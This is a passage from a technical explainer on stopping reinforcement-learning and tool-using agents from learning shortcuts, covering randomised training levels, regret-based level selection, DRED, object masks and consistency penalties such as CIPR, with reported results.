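| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 128 |

When 0.1 per cent of mazes are crossed, about 77 per cent of batches contain none, so most updates do not discourage the shortcut. Random variation between episodes can also easily hide a gain of 0.001.

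Wall colour stops predicting the goal's side only when 50 per cent of the mazes are crossed. Crossing more than that makes the opposite shortcut, "red means right", useful to the agent. If 90 per cent were crossed, that shortcut would score 0.9.

### Randomising the right details

The simplest way to create distinguishing levels is domain randomisation, which sets some details of each level at random. Examples include SMACv2's random starting positions and the irrelevant text added to language-model agents' observations. Making the suspected cue vary independently of what the agent has to do matters more than the amount of variation.

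In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, and the episode ends when it reaches either the cheese or a dish. In most training levels, the walls, the mouse's starting point and the position of the cheese are random, but the cheese is always on the dish. An agent can train on any number of these mazes and still learn to look for the dish. The distinguishing levels separate the two goals by placing the cheese and the dish independently.

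The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs depends partly on how easily its network picks up the cue. The researchers had deliberately made the dish prominent by repeating its position in six of the observation's nine channels. When they used only one channel, agents trained with plain randomisation were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

The developer could rotate the wildfire coordinator's map by a random angle in each training episode, so that wind direction no longer reveals the region. The developer could then no longer use rotated maps as a held-out test.

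Some correlations should stay in the training scenarios because they are part of how the world works. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends randomising within plausible ranges and preserving dependencies between parameters. For example, a wildfire simulator could combine Palisades terrain with Pyrenees wind, but dry weather should still dry out the vegetation.

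Drawing everything independently can also produce unsolvable levels. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) drew instructions and grid worlds separately, so an agent might have to open a red door in a world without doors. Agents trained on these random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, but they did far better when training concentrated on pairs with high regret, a measure that excludes impossible levels.

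### Training on levels with high regret

The regret of a policy π in a level θ is how far its return falls short of the best possible return there:

regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ.

Ordinary training maximises average return. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

minimise over π [ maximum over θ of regret(π, θ) ].

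The rule "red means left" has a regret of 0 in the original mazes and 1 in the crossed ones. If 1 per cent of mazes are crossed, its average regret is 0.01, but its maximum regret is 1 however rare the crossed mazes are. The rule "go to the goal" has a maximum regret of 0.

Training on the levels with the lowest returns would not work as well, because impossible levels have the lowest returns. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in one of their mazes, about 80 per cent of the selected levels were usually unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of levels from the ordinary generator, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. An impossible level has a regret of 0, since no policy could do better there.

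In practice, an algorithm called the adversary searches for levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two versions. The first, prioritised level replay, keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the ordinary generator, runs the agent on them without training, and estimates the regret. In the other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the buffer. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret.

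This process makes rare distinguishing levels common in training. Suppose 1 per cent of new levels are distinguishing and the agent ignores the cheese. Its regret is close to 1 in those levels and close to 0 in the rest, so the distinguishing levels stay in the buffer and the agent trains on them far more than 1 per cent of the time. Once the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and other levels replace them. The developer does not need to know the shortcut in advance.

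### What the theory guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return on any mixture of the levels is within ε of the best possible. This holds because, if the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture. This bound does not depend on the share α, whereas under ordinary training a small α can let the agent learn the shortcut.

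The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary can select any level that the agent might later encounter.
- The reward is correct in the distinguishing levels too. If it also pays for reaching the dish, more of these levels will not help.
- The adversary finds the levels with the most regret. If it falls short by δ, the bound loosens to ε + δ.
- The agent observes everything that distinguishes one level from another.

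The last assumption fails in many tasks. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is guess. Its average return is then 0 and its regret is 1, which training cannot reduce. The training set also contains ordinary mazes where the agent can earn at most 0.9 and could still improve. Regret in these mazes is always below 1, so an ideal adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes and the agent never learns to solve the ordinary ones.

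Beukman and colleagues solve this by fixing the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in the T-mazes, then minimising the maximum regret over the remaining levels, and repeating the process. In experiments with a lot of unavoidable regret, their method kept improving the agent after ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

### Cheese, dishes, keys and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three environments with 13-by-13 mazes. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and in the second it is usually on the dish. The third is a version of Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, with a reward of 1 per chest. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, and the distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests.

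They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent and tested the agents on distinguishing levels only. The table shows roughly what share each method needed to avoid the wrong goal. The last two columns differ in how ACCEL finds the best possible return in a level. In one, it uses the highest return the agent has achieved there, and in the other, it calculates the true maximum with a path-finding algorithm.

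| Environment | Plain randomisation | ACCEL, highest return so far | ACCEL, true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | 1% or less | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | Less than 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | 10% | Worse than plain randomisation | 0.001% |

In the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin, a share of 2 per cent was enough to greatly reduce the problem. The share in the last column is 0.001 per cent, or one level in 100,000. In a run of 200 million training steps, ACCEL draws about 6,100 batches of 256 new levels, and only about 16 of those levels would be distinguishing. ACCEL can still train on them often because it keeps them and makes edited copies.

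Longer training with plain randomisation did not match the regret-based methods overall. In the dish environment, agents with a share of 0.1 per cent gradually improved after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

ACCEL failed in the keys-and-chests environment because it underestimated regret. Suppose the best possible return in a level with three chests is nearly 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 there and averages 0.9. The estimated regret is 0.1, while the true regret is about 2, so ACCEL discards a level that the agent needs. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's edits then worsened the problem by producing more of the wrong levels. Prioritised level replay, which makes no edits, was less affected.

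None of the methods could increase the number of distinguishing levels if they never encountered any. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but not the cheese, so agents still learned the wrong goal when the original generator produced no distinguishing levels. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented this even when the generator produced none.

Some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in certain places. The researchers found this by testing one agent from each setting with the cheese at 122 different positions in a single maze.

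### Other ways to choose levels

Better estimates of regret would make the method more practical. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and that this gets worse as environments grow. The paper's new estimate and level generator together outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

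*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Choosing levels this way may speed up learning in general, but it could miss a consistent shortcut. An agent that always follows "red means left" never succeeds in crossed mazes, so those mazes have a learnability of 0, just like an impossible level, even though their regret would be 1.

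Changing how often the agent trains on each existing scenario does not reliably remove shortcuts either. Corrado and colleagues sample scenario i with a probability proportional to e^(ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is the gap between the agent's return and a target, and η controls how strongly the gap affects sampling. With η = 5 and gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, the two scenarios get 12 and 88 per cent of the training. This stops an agent from neglecting a hard scenario. But an agent that follows "red means left" reaches the target in both training scenarios, so both gaps are 0 and the method samples the scenarios equally, which leaves the shortcut in place.

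### Generating levels that resemble the real task

Minimax-regret training can select any level the simulator allows, including levels that have little to do with the task. Garcin and colleagues developed data-regularised environment design (DRED) to avoid this by creating new levels that resemble a set of original ones.

In their test, the agent has to find a goal in a maze but sees only nearby tiles. Green moss is more common near the goal and orange lava far from it, so a good agent heads for moss and away from lava. These correlations are part of the task, although the simulator can also produce mazes without them.

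DRED first trains a variational autoencoder on 512 original levels. This consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses each level x into a short code z and a decoder that turns codes back into levels. Their training maximises

E[ log p(x | z) ] − β × KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes q(z | x) close to a simple distribution p(z), which helps points between two codes decode into plausible levels. The weight β balances the two.

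While the agent trains, DRED repeatedly picks two original levels, chooses points between their codes and decodes those points into new levels. The agent plays the new levels without learning from them. DRED discards any level the agent never solves and ranks the rest by how badly the agent predicts its returns on them. It then trains the agent more on the levels with large errors. The same adaptive sampling reduced level information in the Procgen experiments.

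DRED also controls the mix of original and generated levels. Apart from a small share reserved for levels it has not used recently, it samples according to

P = (1 − η) × P(original levels only) + η × P(all levels).

Here η rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent starts with the real task and encounters generated levels gradually. The table gives average scores over five seeds, and faster solutions score closer to 1.

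| Training method | Original levels | Held-out levels | Rare layouts | Mazes nine times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Original levels, adaptive sampling | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Original levels, equal sampling | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Plain randomisation | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| ACCEL | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Agents trained with DRED did about as well on the original levels as agents trained only on those levels, and much better on all others. Plain randomisation and ACCEL did badly even on the original levels, because their generated levels had drifted from the task. ACCEL's agents scored 0.66 higher on the levels they were training on than on the original ones. They had learned to solve mazes in which moss and lava meant something different or nothing at all. Their generalisation gap was close to zero because they did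 equally badly on original and held-out levels.

ACCEL's failure here is consistent with the minimax regret theorem. The agent cannot see the whole maze, so it cannot tell whether it is in a level where moss is near the goal. No single policy is best in all the mazes the simulator can produce.

Keeping the original levels in training seems to account for much of DRED's advantage. Starting ACCEL with the 512 original levels raised its held-out score from 0.29 to 0.49. Also phasing in the edited levels gradually, as DRED does, raised the score to 0.77. Replacing the edited levels with levels generated by the autoencoder brought it to 0.82, but this last difference in average score was not statistically significant.

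DRED discourages memorising individual levels, but it could preserve a shortcut that works in all of them. An autoencoder trained on red mazes with the goal on the left and blue mazes with the goal on the right would learn that pairing and mostly generate mazes that repeat it. DRED also needs many original levels, so two hand-picked regions would not be enough to model a third. The developer still has to decide which correlations belong to the task, as the one involving moss does in Garcin and colleagues' mazes, and which training should break.

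### What the changes cost

Searching for useful levels makes training slower. On the same graphics processor, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training runs in the two cheese environments took about 40 minutes with plain randomisation and 80 with the regret-based methods. In the keys and chests environment, they took 60 and 110 minutes. The regret-based methods take longer because they run extra episodes only to test new levels, and those episodes would add more time in a slow simulator.

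A developer might save time by adding distinguishing levels at the end of an existing agent's training. Brown and Young found that early preferences persisted through later training on another goal, but each maze in those runs contained only one object, so the old preference never reduced the agent's reward. Following the old preference would reduce reward in distinguishing levels, so training on them might remove it, though the developer would have to confirm that with the altered-scenario tests.

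Training for every scenario can also make an agent worse in each one. For instance, an agent that cannot tell how slippery the floor is may move cautiously on every floor. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of randomisation for a walking robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. The range made little difference to its sideways speed or turning.

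The best range varies. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested four ranges and found that wider ones lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method that sets the training distribution automatically did about as well as hand-tuned ranges, which could spare developers some trial and error.

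An agent's training score can fall without the agent getting worse, because memorisation may have inflated the old score, as in CoinRun. To tell whether the new agent has lost a shortcut or become too cautious, the developer can compare the old and new agents on fresh levels of each training scenario and on held-out scenarios. If the new agent also does worse on the fresh levels, the range may be too wide, or the old agent may have relied on a cue that all levels of that scenario share.

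## Which changes to the agent's inputs and training objective remove shortcuts?

A developer can also leave the scenarios as they are and change the agent's inputs or training objective. They can withhold the cue so that the policy cannot use it, or leave the cue visible and penalise the policy for acting differently in two versions of a situation that call for the same action.

### Showing the agent only the objects

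Atari agents usually see the whole screen, including colours and scenery that may not matter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents that see only the objects. A detector draws a box around each object, and the method blacks out everything outside the boxes. Object masks keep each object's appearance. Binary masks fill every box with white, leaving only positions and sizes. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type on a separate grid.

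The researchers trained the agents on the original games with three seeds and tested them on HackAtari's variations. The table shows average scores in the original game and then in the altered one.

| Game and change | Whole screen | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours for both boxers | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
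| Pong, lazy opponent | 21.0 → −4.4 | 21.0 → 20.0 | 21.0 → 11.3 | 21.0 → 12.4 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31.8 → 7.3 | 33.1 → 0 | 33.0 → 0 | 33.2 → 7.8 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 |

Binary masks remove colour, so new colours hardly affected agents that used them. None of the masks helped much in Freeway, where the cars' behaviour changed. In Amidar, planes made the agents more sensitive to the enemies' appearance, perhaps because the detector put the pigs on a different grid.

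The Pong result is harder to explain, because the masks leave the opponent's paddle visible. Blüml and colleagues suggest that image-processing networks favour nearby objects, and the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle. An agent that received the objects as a list instead of a picture scored −21 against the lazy opponent. However, masking did not reliably prevent the shortcut. The binary-mask agents' results varied widely, and the object-mask agents' score against the lazy opponent fell from 20.0 to 12.1 when the game randomly repeated some of their previous actions. The SCoBots experiment described earlier removed the cue completely by leaving the opponent out of the input.

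### Hiding something the task needs

Hiding too much of the screen can create a shortcut. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks hide the river. The masked agents still scored as well as agents that saw the whole screen in the original game. Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's layout by playing. But when the river was made straight, the masked agents scored less than half as much as the others. Hiding the river had apparently led them to memorise its original layout, which could not be detected from their scores in the original game.

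A cue can also be irrelevant in one scenario and essential in another. Hiding the wind direction from the wildfire coordinator would stop it from recognising regions by their wind, but the coordinator needs that information to predict where a fire will spread.

A more selective approach is to change how the agent receives the information. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each object's position on the screen with its position relative to one chosen object, the anchor:

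relative position = object's position − anchor's position.

An agent that sees relative positions can learn one response for objects in the same arrangement, wherever they are on the screen. In the game Asterix, for example, the cauldron's relative position is (0, 5) both when the player is at (1, 0) and the cauldron at (1, 5), and when the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9). On HackAtari's variations, agents with absolute positions lost 30 per cent of their performance, agents with relative positions lost 4 per cent, and agents that saw pixels lost 7 per cent. When the researchers shifted the whole scene, the losses were 50 per cent with absolute positions, 1 per cent with relative positions and 88 per cent with pixels.

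How well relative positions work depends on the anchor. In a game of tag, agents made 22.4 catches per episode when the anchor was the player, 1.4 when it was a fixed landmark, and 0.7 when it was an irrelevant moving object. Relative positions also omit the anchor's own location on the map, and some tasks require it. The wildfire coordinator, for example, would still need the fire's distance from the edge of the map.

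Gerigk and colleagues tried to make a visual cue less useful without removing it, using a method they call task scrubbing. Their robot policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. During training, they trained a small classifier to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and trained the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. The features that reveal the task keep changing, so the written instruction becomes a more reliable cue.

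For the robot model π0, scrubbing reduced the shortcut rate from 99 per cent to 0 in tests that swapped the camera viewpoints. Success in those tests rose from 0 to 48 per cent, and success in the original pairings hardly changed. For a newer model, π0.5, one of three seeds kept a shortcut rate of about 90 per cent, and average success in the original pairings fell from 66 to 45 per cent. Classifiers trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so finding the cue with a probe doesn't show that the removal failed.

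### Requiring the same action in an altered picture

Penalties for inconsistent behaviour developed from work on image augmentation, which trains a network on slightly altered pictures. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) shifted each picture by up to four pixels and averaged the agent's value estimates over several shifts.

Using altered pictures directly in PPO distorts the ratio it calculates between an action's current probability and its probability when the agent collected the data. Suppose the agent goes left with probability 0.8 in the original picture and 0.2 in a recoloured copy. The ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 before any update, so PPO computes the update as if the policy had already changed.

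Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using only the original pictures in PPO's own objective and adding penalties for inconsistency:

J = J_PPO − α × [ KL( π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s)) ) + ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )² ].

Here s is the original picture, f(s) is the altered one and α sets the strength of the penalties. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ:

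KL(p ‖ q) = Σ over actions a of p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical. The second penalty does the same for the value predictions.

On the 16 Procgen games, a version that chose the type of alteration automatically scored 40 per cent more than PPO on new levels and 19 per cent more on training levels. The researchers also replaced the backgrounds in training levels and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The change was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for the new method, where 0 means no change, so backgrounds still influenced agents trained with the new method, but less than they influenced PPO agents.

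The two versions must call for the same action. A mirror image of a game, for instance, can change the correct action from left to right. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested the effect of faulty pairs on image classifiers that identify birds. In 10 per cent of the edited pictures, a different kind of bird replaced the original but the label stayed the same. Accuracy on the hardest group of pictures was 96.9 per cent without a consistency penalty and 85.9 per cent with one. Similarly, treating a moved goal as a harmless change in the red and blue maze would teach the agent to ignore the goal.

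General penalties on a network's weights are not a substitute for methods that specify what the network should ignore. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) gives an example in which a penalty that favours using few features made a model rely more on a shortcut. One shortcut feature could replace two relevant ones, so the model put all its weight on the shortcut.

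### Cross-Interface Policy Regularization

Language-model agents need a different comparison. When a developer renames a tool, the agent should choose the same tool but write a different call. Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), developed by Tajdini and colleagues, therefore compares the agent's choices of tool instead of its words. Training has four steps:

1. Replace all tool and argument names with neutral ones, such as function_01 and arg_01, but keep the descriptions. After training, an adapter does the same for any new interface and translates the agent's calls back.
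2. Make a perturbed copy of the interface. Every tool gains a worse twin, which might be slower or lack an argument the task needs. All the tools then get new neutral names and a new order.
3. Let the agent attempt the task several times with each interface, and train it with GRPO on rewards for correct calls and the correct format.
4. Match each tool with its counterpart in the other interface, and penalise differences in how likely the agent is to choose them.

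The training objective, which the method minimises, is

L = L_task + λ₁ × KL_rescore + λ₂ × KL_rollout.

L_task is the GRPO loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties:

KL_rescore = (1/n) × Σ over decisions t of KL( p̃ₜ ‖ pₜ )

KL_rollout = KL( p′ ‖ p ).

The first penalty takes a response that the agent wrote with the neutral names and changes only those names. At each of the n decisions in the response, it compares the probabilities of choosing each tool, or no tool, before (pₜ) and after (p̃ₜ) the change. The second penalty uses the full copy, including the twins. New tools can require different reasoning, so the agent writes separate responses for each interface, and the penalty compares the average probabilities, p and p′. In both cases, training moves the agent's choices in the altered interface towards its choices in the original neutral one, which stay fixed.

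Suppose an agent has two tools, a weather forecast called function_01 and a weather archive called function_02. When asked about tomorrow's weather, it chooses the forecast with probability 0.9 and the archive with probability 0.1. The developer then swaps the two names. The table shows the first penalty for three possible agents.

| What the agent follows | Forecast after the swap | Archive after the swap | Penalty |
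|---|---|---|---|
| The descriptions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Partly the names | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31 |
| The names | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 |

Matching the tools is essential because a penalty that compared probabilities by name would be 0 for the agent that follows the names and 1.76 for the agent that reads the descriptions.

The second penalty strongly discourages choosing a twin. Suppose that in the full copy the agent chooses the forecast with probability 0.8, the archive with 0.1 and the forecast's twin with 0.1. The twin does not exist in the original interface, so its reference probability is 0, which the method replaces with a tiny number to keep the logarithm finite. With 10⁻¹², the penalty is

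0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/10⁻¹²) = 2.44.

Almost all of this comes from the twin. The task loss is still needed, because an agent that always chose the archive would be wrong every time but receive no inconsistency penalty.

### How much the penalty adds

Tajdini and colleagues trained two models on 3,920 tool-use examples and tested them on 2,501 tasks, using 13 kinds of interface change that were absent from training. Some changes added typing errors or distracting tools. Others added an equivalent tool with a different cost or speed, then gave the familiar name to the worse tool and a new name to the better one. In one version of these tests, the user asked for the cheaper or faster tool. In the other, the user only asked the agent to describe the tools before acting.

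The table gives the percentage of correct calls. "Varied interfaces" means training on the same neutral names and perturbed copies as CIPR, but without CIPR's penalties. This applies scenario randomisation to interfaces.

| Model and training | Original interface | Typing errors and distractors | Better tool, requested | Better tool, not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
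| Qwen2.5-3B, varied interfaces | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CIPR | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, standard | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, varied interfaces | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, CIPR | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, held-out interface changes reduce a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25 per cent, and CIPR recovers 10.5 per cent. The closest match in the results is the last column for Qwen3.5-4B, where accuracy with standard training falls by 24.6 percentage points, from 84.8 to 60.2. Varied interfaces alone recover 10.5 points and CIPR recovers 12.8, so the penalties add only 2.3.

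For the smaller model, neutral names account for much of the improvement. When the user requested the better tool, giving the standard agent neutral names at test time raised its accuracy from 29.3 to 46.0 per cent. Varied interfaces raised it to 51.5 per cent, and the penalties raised it to 53.6. Each result comes from a single training run, so gains of two or three points could be partly due to chance. The last column is also a debatable test of shortcuts, because both tools do the job and the user has not asked for the cheaper or faster one.

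Tajdini and colleagues also applied the first penalty to AgentLM-7B, which had learned from recorded episodes. Before this extra training, renaming the web shop's two actions with synonyms cut the agent's average reward from 78.9 to 5.5. Afterward, its average reward with the synonyms was 76.0. Its reward was still zero when the two actions' names were swapped, so it still needs the adapter that hides misleading names.

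### Checking that the shortcut is gone

A developer should first retest the agent on changes that training did not include. On the kind of perturbed copy used in training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.8 per cent with varied interfaces and 83.8 per cent with CIPR, so CIPR's advantage appeared only with new changes. The retest should include more than one set of new changes, because CIPR did not keep its advantage on all of them. On RoTBench, a separate test that corrupts tool and parameter names, the same model scored 49.0 per cent with varied interfaces and 39.7 per cent with CIPR, both with neutral names.

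The new changes should also not be used to choose settings. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of scrubbing partly by how well it worked on swapped pairings, the same kind of test they used to report results. Fixing the strength first and then testing on a new cue would be a stronger test.

CIPR did not reduce accuracy on the original interfaces of the 2,501 single-step tasks, but the result was different in the original scenarios of longer customer-service tasks. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's average rewards on the longer tasks, out of 100.

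| Task and training | Original interface | Average over altered interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, standard | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Airline, CIPR | 68.0 | 71.9 |
| Retail, standard | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Retail, CIPR | 57.3 | 56.3 |

CIPR had the smaller gap between the original and altered interfaces, but its rewards were lower on both. The original scores are uncertain by about 12 to 14 points for the airline and 4 to 11 for retail, so chance may explain part of the drop. In the single-step tests without a request for the better tool, the CIPR agent was also slightly more likely than the standard agent to call no tool, and an agent that calls no tool in either interface is behaving consistently.

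Finally, the developer should check whether the agent has replaced the old shortcut with a new one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that the usual tests show only that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses relevant features. In one of Tajdini and colleagues' experiments, neutral names removed the cue that familiar names had given, but the perturbed interface added only one similar tool and did not shuffle the order. The agent learned to rely on position. Its accuracy was 70.8 per cent when the better tool came first and 16.5 per cent when the worse one did. The full method reduced this difference but did not eliminate it, with accuracies of 60.5 and 46.9 per cent.

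Removing one shortcut can also expose another that was already there. In Alavi's simplified model, a classifier is correct when

relevant evidence + cues that agree with the answer − cues that disagree > 0.

Suppose the bird contributes 3 to the classifier's score, the background 2 and a watermark 4. When only the watermark is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the classifier is correct. If training removes its reliance on the background, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. Alavi observed the same effect in trained networks. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, but raised accuracy on the hardest group from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Removing both shortcuts raised accuracy on the hardest group to 98.2 per cent. The developer therefore needs the results for each combination of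 cues, because a drop in one group does not mean the removal failed overall.

A developer could train the wildfire coordinator with a penalty for differences between its tactic probabilities on original and rotated maps. The developer could then use mirror-image maps as a new test, and compare scores on the original maps to check whether the penalty had made the coordinator worse at its existing tasks. The developer would also need to repeat the tests of the identifier and the coordinates, in case the coordinator had switched to one of those cues.
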